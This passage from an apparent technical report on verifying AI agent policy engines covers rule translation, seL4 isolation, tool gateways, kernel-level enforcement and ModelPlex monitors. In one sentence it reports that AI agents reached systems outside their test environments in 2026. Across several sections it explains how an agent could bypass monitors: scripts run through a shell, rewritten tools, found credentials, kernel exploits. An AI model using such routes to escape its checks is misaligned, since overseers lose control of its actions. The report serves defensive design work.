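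A buyer needs to know what share of cases the service leaves undecided, and AWS's announcement does not give it. A service that confirmed 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 correct answers and left the other 900 undecided would make no unsound judgments, but it would be almost useless. The share probably also depends on the confidence threshold that the customer sets for the translation. A stricter threshold should let through fewer errors but leave more cases undecided. A system that controls actions has to permit or deny every undecided case, so a hospital that chose the safe option of denying them would delay treatment when the translation was too uncertain.

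The figures also depend on an earlier translation, in which a language model extracts rules from the customer's document. The service checks a chatbot's answer against those rules, so if they misstate the document, the verdict can be wrong even when the answer is translated perfectly. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

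Academic benchmarks can also exclude hard sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that translates requirements into temporal logic. Before testing it, the developers removed 48.43% of the data in existing test sets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two most strictly filtered sets. Removing sentences without a clear right answer makes such scores meaningful, but a hospital translating its own procedures cannot leave those sentences out.

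### Translating a rule several times

Repeated translation can turn an ambiguity into something people can see. If one attempt at the pharmacist's sentence produces rule A and another produces rule B, an SMT solver can search for a patient with kidney disease for whom exactly one of these statements is true:

rate ≤ 5

*G* + *q* ≤ 50

The solver would find a case like Ana's, and the hospital would learn that the sentence needs clarification before any agent uses the pump.

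*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that applies this method to a medical device. The test set is 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly translates requirements into logic, with its randomness setting raised to produce different readings, and the solver Z3 performs the logical checks.

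The method works only if the translations fail in different ways. Suppose each of three translators has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong reading. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong only once in 1,000 sentences. But if language models tend to favor the wrong reading, all three may choose it, and their agreement will hide the mistake. Kahani and colleagues' three versions of the GDPR consent rule had this weakness. Using models from different companies may help, but those models were trained on much of the same text.

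A shared vocabulary can also hide ambiguities. The solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same variables, so every translation in VERIMED uses one fixed list of 85. If the pump's list had a single true-or-false variable called `kidney_disease`, all the translations would use it in the same way. Whoever wrote the software that sets the variable would then decide whether it meant a diagnosis or a laboratory result, and comparing the formulas would not reveal that choice. *NeuroSTAR* identifies a vocabulary problem, a gap in the basic statements available to formulas, as the main obstacle to formalizing laws.

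### Showing cases to the people who know

With Automated Reasoning checks, people who cannot read logic can still test the extracted rules. The service generates scenarios from the rules, and a person marks each one as possible or impossible and can add a comment in ordinary language. A pharmacist, for example, can judge whether Ana should receive 8 mg per hour until the pump has delivered 10 mg. AWS recommends this review as the first step for anyone who is not an expert in logic. Customers can save these judgments as tests and rerun them after every change to the policy.

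The choice of scenarios matters more than their number. A random patient would probably not have kidney disease, so the pharmacist's answer would reveal nothing about the new rule. If two candidate rules disagree on a scenario, her answer eliminates one of them. Narrowing six candidates to one takes at least three well-chosen yes-or-no questions in the worst case, because two answers can distinguish only four possibilities. This method works only if the rule she has in mind is among the candidates. If it is not, her answers may eliminate all six, which is a useful warning, or leave one that happens to match her answers so far.

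AWS has since automated the repair of policies that fail such tests. According to AWS, the software diagnoses a failed test and proposes a change to the logic, which the customer must approve. A repair can pass every saved test and still be wrong. If Ana's case failed, for example, the software could add an exception that covers only patients who have received exactly 30 mg. A reviewer who sees only that all tests now pass would approve it. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to test new scenarios near the boundary of the repaired rule.

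### Replaying past actions

Greenlight can show which recorded calls a new rule would block. This preview is a good way to find rules that are too strict. If the hospital's logs contain 500 pump changes that nurses considered correct, and a new rule would have blocked 200 of them, somebody has probably mistranslated the rule.

Replay is much weaker at finding rules that are too permissive. A log of harmless actions contains nothing that the missing rule should have stopped. Even a log with some harmful actions may not include the rare combination on which two readings differ. If 20 of the 500 changes were for patients with kidney disease, and all 20 used both a low rate and a small amount, rules A and B would give the same result for every change in the log.

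People also have to judge the blocked calls, because only someone who knows what the agent should have done can tell a violation from legitimate work.

### Making the written rule easier to translate

Since nobody can prove mutual entailment, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three ways to relax it and treats each as an open research problem. The first is grounding, which means fixing what the words refer to. The hospital could define "kidney disease" as a laboratory result below a stated threshold and name the database field that holds the result. The second is to restrict the form of the written rules or of the policies until their agreement can be checked reliably. The third is to provide each translator with a bound on how far the policy may diverge from its source.

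Random sampling can give a limited bound of this kind. Suppose the hospital draws 300 pump requests at random from normal use, a pharmacist judges each one without seeing the engine's decision, and the two agree every time. By the rule used earlier for the IAM engine, the rate of disagreement is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound covers only ordinary requests. An attacker who controls the agent's input would look for cases where the policy and the pharmacist disagree, and could use the same one repeatedly.

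The easiest improvement for the pump is to reword the sentence, which the pharmacist could write as: "If the patient's latest kidney result is below the threshold, forbid any program that would bring the 24-hour total above 50 mg." Translating this is almost mechanical, and a second person can compare it with the Cedar rule line by line. A hospital can do this because it owns its instructions and has only a few for the pump. LoanLogics cannot rewrite the thousands of policies its customers receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Where two of those policies conflict, Greenlight may expose the contradiction, but as Bice told Computertrends, people have to decide how to resolve it. He declined to estimate what that work would cost.

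## seL4: proofs down to machine code

Even rules that express exactly what the hospital intends have no effect on an action that never reaches the engine. The fourth claim behind a guarantee is therefore complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the engine. This depends largely on the software underneath the engine, and most designers of agent monitors assume it. In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their test environments, which shows that mediation needs its own assurance.

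The most thorough proofs of this kind concern seL4, an open-source kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can defeat every check that runs on top of it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code and seL4 at 10,000 to 12,000. seL4 is a microkernel, so it only keeps programs apart, shares out the hardware and passes messages, while ordinary programs provide files, networking and device drivers. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and seL4 meets that condition.

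### Access through capabilities

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that names one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and gives its holder certain rights over that object. The kernel stores these tokens where programs cannot forge or alter them. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, seL4 has six system calls, and five of them require a capability. The sixth only gives up the processor.

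When the system starts, the kernel hands the capabilities for all free memory to one initial program, which divides them among the others. The invented hospital could set up the computer that controls its pumps like this:

| Component | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Agent software | Its own memory; sending to the gateway |
| Gateway and policy engine | Their own memory; receiving from the agent; sending to the pump driver |
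| Pump driver | Its own memory; receiving from the gateway; the pump's connection |

The agent software has no capability for the driver's channel, so its only route to the pump on this computer is through the gateway. The hospital must also ensure that the gateway never passes its own capability for the driver to the agent, because seL4 lets programs delegate their rights.

A capability for sending messages can carry a badge, a number that the kernel delivers with each message and that the sender cannot change. If every agent has a different badge, the engine can identify the sender without relying on anything the agent wrote.

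### From the specification to the binary

The central theorem, which Klein (2009) describes, connects three versions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each system call does. A more detailed design adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them efficiently. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that each version refines the one above it, meaning that it can do nothing the higher version does not allow. A later proof did the same for the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. If *B*(*x*) is the set of all behaviours of version *x*, the results form a chain:

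*B*(binary) ⊆ *B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(design) ⊆ *B*(specification)

If every behaviour the specification allows is safe, every behaviour of the binary is safe too, so analysts can study the specification and ignore the C code. The theorem also rules out classes of faults such as buffer overflows and infinite loops in the kernel, because the specification doesn't allow them.

Automatic tools, including SMT solvers, compare the C compiler's output for seL4 with the meaning of the C code. The team did this instead of proving the compiler correct, so compiler faults matter only if they affect seL4. The verified IAM engine's translation into Java has no comparable proof.

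### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could follow its specification perfectly and still be insecure, if the specification allowed one program to overwrite another. The team therefore proved security properties of the specification as well. microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) states the integrity theorem in plain terms. In simplified form, for every program *a* and every block of memory *m*:

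*a*, or the kernel acting for *a*, changes *m* → *a* holds a capability that authorizes the change

On the pump computer, this means that the agent cannot alter the engine's code, its policies or its record of past doses.

Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn another program's data without authorization. This property is harder to carry from the specification down to the code, because it compares runs with different secrets. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1. Code that returned 0 for one secret and 1 for another would meet the specification but still leak the secret. The seL4 team therefore had to use a formulation of confidentiality that refinement preserves.

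The confidentiality theorem also applies to fewer boundaries than the integrity theorem. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, confidentiality holds only between programs in different domains, which are groups of programs that seL4's domain scheduler runs in turn.

### Which theorem covers which processor

The proofs apply only to particular configurations. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements:

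| Configuration | C code follows specification | Binary follows C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with real-time extensions | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

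The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, finished two of these proofs in 2026, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and the correctness proof for the real-time extensions on RISC-V. *The seL4 verification project*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, reports the binary results for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V. All the proofs assume a single processor core, although most current processors have several.

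These gaps affect the design of an agent system. Most agent software expects Linux, which can run on seL4 inside a virtual machine. No seL4 configuration has both virtual machine support and a proof of the binary, so a designer who puts the agent in a virtual machine on 64-bit Arm has to trust the compiler. The designer could instead run the agent on a separate computer and keep only the gateway and the policy engine on seL4.

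### What the proofs cost

Klein gives the effort for the original correctness proof, which covered the steps from specification to C code:

| Part of the original project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Isabelle proofs, with frameworks and libraries | 200,000 lines |
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof of seL4 itself | 11 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

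Excluding shared frameworks and libraries, the seL4 proofs come to 165,000 lines, or about 19 lines of proof per line of C. The ratio for the IAM engine was lower, at 5 to 1, partly because Dafny automates more of the proof. Kernels are also harder to reason about because almost every operation changes data that other operations rely on. The seL4 team had to prove more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the step from specification to design.

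Testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were simple slips. For example, the Arm interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero instead. Many of these slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years, because the team could reuse its tools. Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Doubling the features of a policy engine could therefore quadruple the effort needed to prove it correct.

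Changing a verified kernel also takes far more work than the programming alone. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and implement, and less than a week to prove. Adding single-use reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel, and verifying it again took about a person-year. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and Heiser now puts the proofs at well over a million lines.

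### The remaining assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what still has to be true for the theorems to apply. Four assumptions matter most for a policy engine:

- The hardware works as its formal model predicts. A faulty or overheated processor can break any guarantee.
- About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. The assembly code includes the handling of caches, the processor's fast copies of memory.
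- No device misuses direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A misbehaving card could overwrite the kernel or the policy engine.
- For confidentiality, no secret leaks through timing. One program may be able to infer another's data from how long its own operations take, and the proofs do not cover such channels.

Hardware called an IOMMU can restrict which memory a device reaches, but the verified configurations do not cover its use. The original confidentiality proof had stricter conditions, including disabled DMA and no interrupts from devices, according to NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the team then worked. A gateway that met these conditions would have to check its network card repeatedly for new messages and copy each one itself.

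Faults occur in these unproved parts. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw, present in every earlier version, that let a program with certain capabilities crash the whole system. The program could request cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped, and the kernel did not check for this. The flaw affected verified 32-bit Arm configurations because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works correctly. Another flaw let one virtual machine overwrite a processor register belonging to another, a small breach of integrity that affected some verified configurations.

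For version 17, the developers then audited the code that the proofs don't cover, partly in response to problems that Anthropic had reported. The seL4 Foundation says nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed that proof in 2009. This is the developers' own claim, but outsiders have been able to check it since the code and proofs became public in 2014. A deployer looking for where the next fault is likely to be can start with the list of assumptions.

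### A policy engine on top of seL4

With the capabilities set up as in the pump example, seL4 would meet two of Anderson's conditions on that computer. The agent could not tamper with the engine, and it could not reach the pump driver except through the gateway. Both would hold even if an attacker controlled all of the agent's software. The set-up needs checking, because a single extra capability could open another route. For 32-bit Arm, the team has also verified a program that reads a description of which components should hold which capabilities and configures the system to match at startup.

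The kernel would not improve the engine's decisions. If the engine mishandled a forbid rule, seL4 would still deliver the overdose command to the pump driver. The engine needs its own correctness proof, which would assume that whatever the engine runs on works correctly. The IAM engine, for example, needs a Java runtime. Running such an engine in a Linux virtual machine would be convenient, but an attacker who broke into that copy of Linux could change the engine's answers without violating any seL4 theorem.

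The gateway's translation of tool calls, the step that went wrong in the Express package, would also remain unproved. So would the network software and the drivers, though these can be small. Heiser compares a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, with a 4,775-line Linux driver for the same hardware, and reports that automatic tools look able to verify components the size of the LionsOS driver. Connecting such proofs to the kernel's specification is still a research project, for which Trustworthy Systems announced a grant in March 2026 as part of a plan to verify all of LionsOS.

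A kernel also controls only its own computer, so it could not block the pump's maintenance page. The hospital would have to configure the pump to accept only commands signed with a key that the gateway alone holds, and someone would have to check that the pump's software enforces this.

Few teams will build an agent system on seL4 from scratch, since it comes without a file system, networking or drivers. Cloud customers may get similar isolation from their provider. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a formally verified component that separates customers' virtual machines on AWS's Graviton5 servers, and named seL4 among its inspirations. This component could stop an agent in one virtual machine from altering a policy engine in another, but the network rules between the machines would still determine whether the agent could bypass the policy engine.

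### A separate tool gateway

Most deployments secure mediation with methods that are weaker but take less work. The simplest is a separate gateway like AgentCore's. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway they built that uses Cedar and also edits what passes through it. It can narrow a database query before sending it and remove confidential fields from the reply before the model reads it.

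Only the gateway holds the passwords and keys for the tools. This helps guard against bypass, because an agent that found another route to a database would still have no credentials for it. The safeguard fails if the agent finds credentials elsewhere, or if a service on the network requires none.

Millstone and colleagues compared agents with and without the gateway on simulated business services. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In the main comparison, the gateway lowered the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but it also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. These figures are good evidence that the gateway enforces its rules on the calls it receives, but not that it receives every call (complete mediation), which the researchers assume. They also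 proved that an agent's own policy can never widen the limits set by the data's owner, provided that calls pass through the gateway.

### Enforcement in the operating system

A gateway checks the tool call but not what the tool then does. Suppose a project forbids committing code before running the tests. An agent can write a script that commits the code, then ask its shell tool to run the script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, where a commit looks the same whether the agent typed the command or a script ran it. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small checked programs into the kernel. Its rules apply to every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and can depend on earlier events.

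ActPlane blocks individual operations as they happen, without the trial run that Tether uses. It increased the running time of agent tasks by 1.9% and of a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. On a test set drawn from real project rules, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives. One of these also enforced rules in the kernel but gave the agent no explanation, so some of ActPlane's advantage comes from telling the agent how to comply.

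ActPlane guarantees that it checks every event delivered to its configured hooks. An agent could evade a rule that matches the command `git` by writing its own version of Git, although its file and network operations would remain visible. Zheng and colleagues also exclude attacks on the Linux kernel, which is a large exclusion because Heiser cites about ten critical Linux exploits a year. ActPlane monitors more routes than a gateway does, but an agent able to use one of those exploits could switch it off.

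### Attested confidential hardware

Neither approach protects the engine from whoever runs the computer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed for the case where an attacker controls the cloud provider's software. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the server, and extends this protection to the graphics processor that runs the language model. Inside the virtual machine, the hardware enforces three privilege levels. Agents run at the lowest, and the orchestrator that checks their actions against the policy runs one level above, where the agents cannot alter it.

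Omega also uses attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of which software it has loaded. A hospital could use this report to confirm that a distant server is running the approved engine with the approved policy. Attestation identifies the software but gives no evidence that it is correct. If the orchestrator has a fault that lets some tool calls through unchecked, attestation will not reveal it. Bodea and colleagues also trust the processor's design and do not address physical attacks or leaks through timing.

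| Approach | Basis for believing that nothing bypasses the check | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gateway | The agent has no credentials and no other network route | The gateway, the network settings and every service behind them |
| ActPlane | Linux reports the chosen events from all of the agent's processes | The whole Linux kernel, ActPlane's own code and the choice of events |
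| Omega | The hardware separates the agents from the orchestrator | The processors and Omega's unproved runtime software |
| seL4 | A proof that programs can do only what their capabilities allow | The hardware, the boot and assembly code, devices with DMA and the capability set-up |

seL4's theorems apply only if the computer has loaded the verified kernel, and attestation could provide evidence of that to someone who cannot inspect the machine. A gateway running on seL4 could keep the tools' credentials in memory that the agent cannot read through any channel the proof covers.

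## ModelPlex: carrying a safety proof over to a physical system

An engine running on seL4 can ensure that every command is checked before it reaches a machine, but not that the machine then does what the policy's authors expected. That is part of the fifth claim behind a guarantee, and for a vehicle or a robot it depends on brakes, road surfaces and sensors. ModelPlex is a method for checking that a running machine's behaviour still fits the assumptions of a safety proof.

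### Denying a command to a moving vehicle

A policy engine can deny a refund without doing anything else, but if it denies a command to a moving vehicle, something has to send a safe command instead because the vehicle keeps moving. Run-time assurance lets an unverified controller act only while a verified monitor classifies its actions as safe, and otherwise hands control to a verified fallback. In Simplex, a version of this arrangement from the 1990s, the untrusted controller normally controls the vehicle, and the fallback is a simple action such as full braking.

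The controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse, because the monitor checks only its commands. A bad controller will constantly trigger the fallback, which keeps the vehicle safe but prevents it from doing its job.

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still work. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this with a water tank that must not overflow. The easiest monitor to write checks whether the water is above the maximum level, so it reacts only after the tank has overflowed.

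### When a vehicle may accelerate

Suppose a vehicle is driving at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. Its controller chooses a new command at least every *e* seconds, and the vehicle can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *B*. In the worst case, it accelerates at *A* for a whole period before the fallback can brake:

1. During that period, it covers *e*·*v* + *A*·*e*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *A*·*e*.
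2. Braking from that speed takes a further (*v* + *A*·*e*)²/(2*B*).
3. Adding the two distances gives the condition for accelerating:

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*A*·*e*²/2 + *e*·*v*)

Let *v* be 10 m/s, *A* 2 m/s², *B* 5 m/s² and *e* 0.1 s. The vehicle covers 1.01 m while accelerating, reaches 10.2 m/s and needs another 10.4 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 11.4 m away. If it braked immediately, it would stop in 10 m.

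The safety proof uses the invariant *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *d*, which means that the vehicle can still stop in time. The proof assumes that this holds at the start. If the vehicle accelerates, the condition above ensures that it can still stop afterwards. If it brakes, its stopping distance and its distance to the obstacle shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. Since *v*²/(2*B*) is never negative, *d* never falls below zero, so the vehicle never passes through the obstacle.

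### Three monitors from one model

Mitsch and Platzer write such models as hybrid programs, which combine a controller's separate decisions with differential equations for continuous motion. A model of the vehicle has two parts:

- *ctrl*: choose any acceleration *a* from −*B* to *A* if the distance condition holds, and otherwise set *a* to −*B*.
- *plant*: for at most *e* seconds, let *d*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = *a*, with *v* ≥ 0.

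The safety theorem is:

*v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *d* → [(*ctrl*; *plant*)\*] *d* ≥ 0

The star means that the two parts repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that *d* ≥ 0 holds after every possible run. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs, can check proofs of such statements.

The safety theorem is about equations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that renaming a proved model of a bouncing ball `car.kyx` would not make any car safer. ModelPlex connects the theorem to a real car by comparing the states measured before and after a step. If some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the later one, the theorem covers the later state too.

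Checking this directly would mean solving differential equations while the vehicle drives. ModelPlex does the difficult reasoning in advance and reduces the check to arithmetic on the measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the run-time check as finishing the proof with concrete measurements.

ModelPlex derives three kinds of monitor. For the vehicle, they would work like this:

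| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command takes effect | The model allows this command at the current speed and distance |
| Model monitor | At the next measurement | The new speed and distance fit the equations, within a tolerance |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect | The vehicle will stay safe even if its motion deviates from the equations by up to a stated bound |

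KeYmaera X derives the formulas by proof because people easily get them wrong. For example, the water-tank model sets a clock to zero before each period of continuous flow. The clock has been running by the time of the next measurement, so the monitor should check that it reads between zero and the maximum period. An engineer might mistakenly have the monitor check that it reads zero.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) summarizes ModelPlex's central result, which is that the system is safe if the monitoring formula is true for the current measurements and control choices. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate measurements and a model that includes everything that matters for safety.

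### The same proof on a wet road

Suppose rain lowers the vehicle's real braking deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², and the obstacle is 11.5 m away. The controller monitor still uses *B* = 5, so it permits acceleration. After 0.1 s, the vehicle is 10.5 m from the obstacle and travelling at 10.2 m/s. It needs 17.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.4 m/s even though the fallback brakes as hard as it can. The collision doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s².

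The model monitor would detect the mismatch too late. While the vehicle accelerates, its motion fits the equations. The mismatch first appears after 0.1 s of braking, when the speed has fallen by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. By then the vehicle needs 16.3 m to stop and has only 9.5 m. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a system may already be unsafe when its model monitor reports a deviation.

The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this, but somebody has to decide in advance how far reality may deviate from the model. If the deviation could be unlimited, as Mitsch and Platzer explain, no guarantee is possible. A larger allowance makes the vehicle more cautious on every road:

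| Lowest braking deceleration allowed for | Distance needed to accelerate at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry road) | 11.4 m |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 18.4 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 53.0 m |

A vehicle that always allowed for ice would be almost impossible to use in a city. The designer could add a sensor that estimates grip and adjust *B* to match, but the guarantee would then depend on that sensor. Tether similarly depends on Isolate, which infers what a shell command did.

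### VeriPhy's path to machine code

A correct monitoring formula can still go wrong as a program, because computers do not calculate with exact real numbers and compilers have faults. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a tool that turns a proved model into machine code and proves that each step preserves safety:

1. KeYmaera X combines the monitors and the fallback into one program, called a sandbox, and proves it safe.
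2. A proof in Isabelle justifies replacing each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers, one at or below the true value and one at or above it.
3. A proof in HOL4, another proof assistant, shows that a program in the language CakeML carries out the sandbox correctly. CakeML's compiler, which also has a correctness proof, then produces machine code.

Some comparisons between pairs of integers have no definite answer. If one distance is between 5 and 7 cm and another is between 6 and 8 cm, the program cannot determine which is greater. VeriPhy treats such a result as a failed check and uses the fallback, so rounding can make the machine use the fallback more often but cannot make it less safe.

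Bohrer and colleagues also wrote a separate checker for KeYmaera X's proofs and proved it sound in Isabelle. It rechecked the proof for their robot in 6.5 seconds. A fault in KeYmaera X alone would therefore probably not get a false safety theorem accepted.

The trusted computing base still includes the software that solves arithmetic problems in the proofs, some definitions translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL4, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. VeriPhy also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory. A kernel such as seL4 could enforce this.

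The guarantee no longer holds if the check on the physical environment fails. The sandbox then raises an alarm and returns control to ordinary, unverified code, which can try to recover. The guarantee still holds when the sandbox replaces a bad command, because the environment fits the model and the proof covers the fallback.

### Experiments with a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm per second. In their model, the robot may drive only if the obstacle is at least as far away as the robot could travel at top speed before the next check. With at most 0.22 s between checks, this distance is 5.5 cm.

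The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it under each of two controllers. Controller A drove at a chosen speed and stopped when necessary. Controller B deliberately sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The monitor rejected Controller B's command, and the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm away. The robot also followed an obstacle that moved away, and it stopped before reaching one that approached.

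In simulation, the monitors tolerated small sensor errors and raised an alarm for large errors and for an obstacle that moved maliciously. Bohrer and colleagues write that the unproved recovery kept the simulated robot safe in these cases, but in their graph's caption they mention a collision caused by the environment.

These experiments are good evidence that the generated code is fast and precise enough to use and does not stop the robot unnecessarily, but they are weak evidence about larger machines. The robot is so slow that its model treats stopping as instantaneous, with a margin of about 2.5 cm added to the measured distance. A road vehicle needs the more complicated braking model. Bohrer and colleagues also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for motion with controlled acceleration, but tested only the robot on hardware. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic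 Logic* lists later work on robots that follow a series of waypoints.

A more basic limit is the sensor, which detects about 94% of obstacles. If it misses one, it may report a long clear path. The environment check will then pass, because it requires only that the measurement arrive on time and that the reported distance be large enough for the current speed. The controller monitor will permit top speed, and the robot can hit the obstacle without an alarm. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the sensor readings are sound. Comparing each distance with the previous one could catch some sudden jumps, but it would also raise an alarm when somebody moved an obstacle out of the way.

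### From the pump to the patient

A hospital could use the same arrangement for the hypothetical infusion pump. At 6 mg per hour, the pump should deliver 3 mg in half an hour. If it reported 5 mg, a model monitor would detect a fault.

Choosing the fallback is harder. Stopping the pump is safe for some drugs but could kill a patient who needs the drug to maintain blood pressure. A verified fallback is useful only if some action is known to be safe in every state the monitor allows, and there may be no such action for some patients.

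The pump's flow is also much easier to model than the patient's response. The same dose can affect two patients very differently because of age, kidney function, other medicines and factors that nobody has measured. The hospital can prove that a patient receives no more than 100 mg without modeling the body, but it needs clinical evidence to know that 100 mg is safe.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

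*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed extending this kind of proof to powerful AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example, the equations of motion are the world model, *d* ≥ 0 is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

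Dickson (2024) objected that biology, medicine and human behaviour lack models adequate for such proofs. The vehicle's model needs only a few numbers, and one wrong number still caused a crash. An AI that designs drugs or persuades people acts on systems for which nobody has a comparable set of equations. Faster theorem proving does not supply the missing knowledge of how those systems behave.

One possible reply is to include uncertainty in the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple founded and Nora Ammann now directs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the programme's theorists want models that cover both uncertainty with known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. This would make some proofs possible without an exact model. But the table of braking distances shows the drawback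 of wide bounds, and a bound wide enough to include every patient might permit no useful dose.

A specification can also set a weaker requirement, such as Ammann's example of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This suits medicine better than a guarantee of no harm, since an untreated patient may also die. The verifier would still need a model of what happens with and without a drug.

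Ammann also proposes checking at run time whether observations still fit the mathematical model, as ModelPlex does. This works well if deviations appear early and a safe fallback exists. The check would have come too late on the wet road, as it would for a drug whose side effects take years to appear.

Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a reasonable goal, but adopting it means accepting much of Dickson's point. A consistent model of an epidemic can still predict the wrong number of deaths, so a proof based on it would not guarantee that an AI's advice was safe.

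Dickson's objection is therefore strong against guarantees about health or human behaviour, but much weaker against narrow limits on machines and software, because proving that an agent cannot exceed a dose limit or bypass a gateway does not require a theory of biology.

### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams would work on methods for providing quantitative safety guarantees.

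The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected it to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to an open-source toolkit for mathematical modeling and proof.

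ARIA then cancelled its second call for projects on physical systems and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

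ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to a failure to model the physical world, so they do not show that Dickson was right. But they move most of the effort to software, where his objection is weakest because programs have exact meanings. Software verification has also succeeded before. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew.

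The physical projects that ARIA had already funded will continue to their scheduled end. One team is modeling pharmaceutical supply chains and has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. Its results could show how far a world model can cover a system that depends on human decisions, though the movement of medicines is easier to model than their effects on patients.

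## Aviation and industrial safety standards: how evidence scales with harm

Aviation regulators and industrial safety engineers have spent decades working out how much evidence is enough for software that could kill people. Their standards offer a guide for policy engines.

### Severity classes and software levels in aviation

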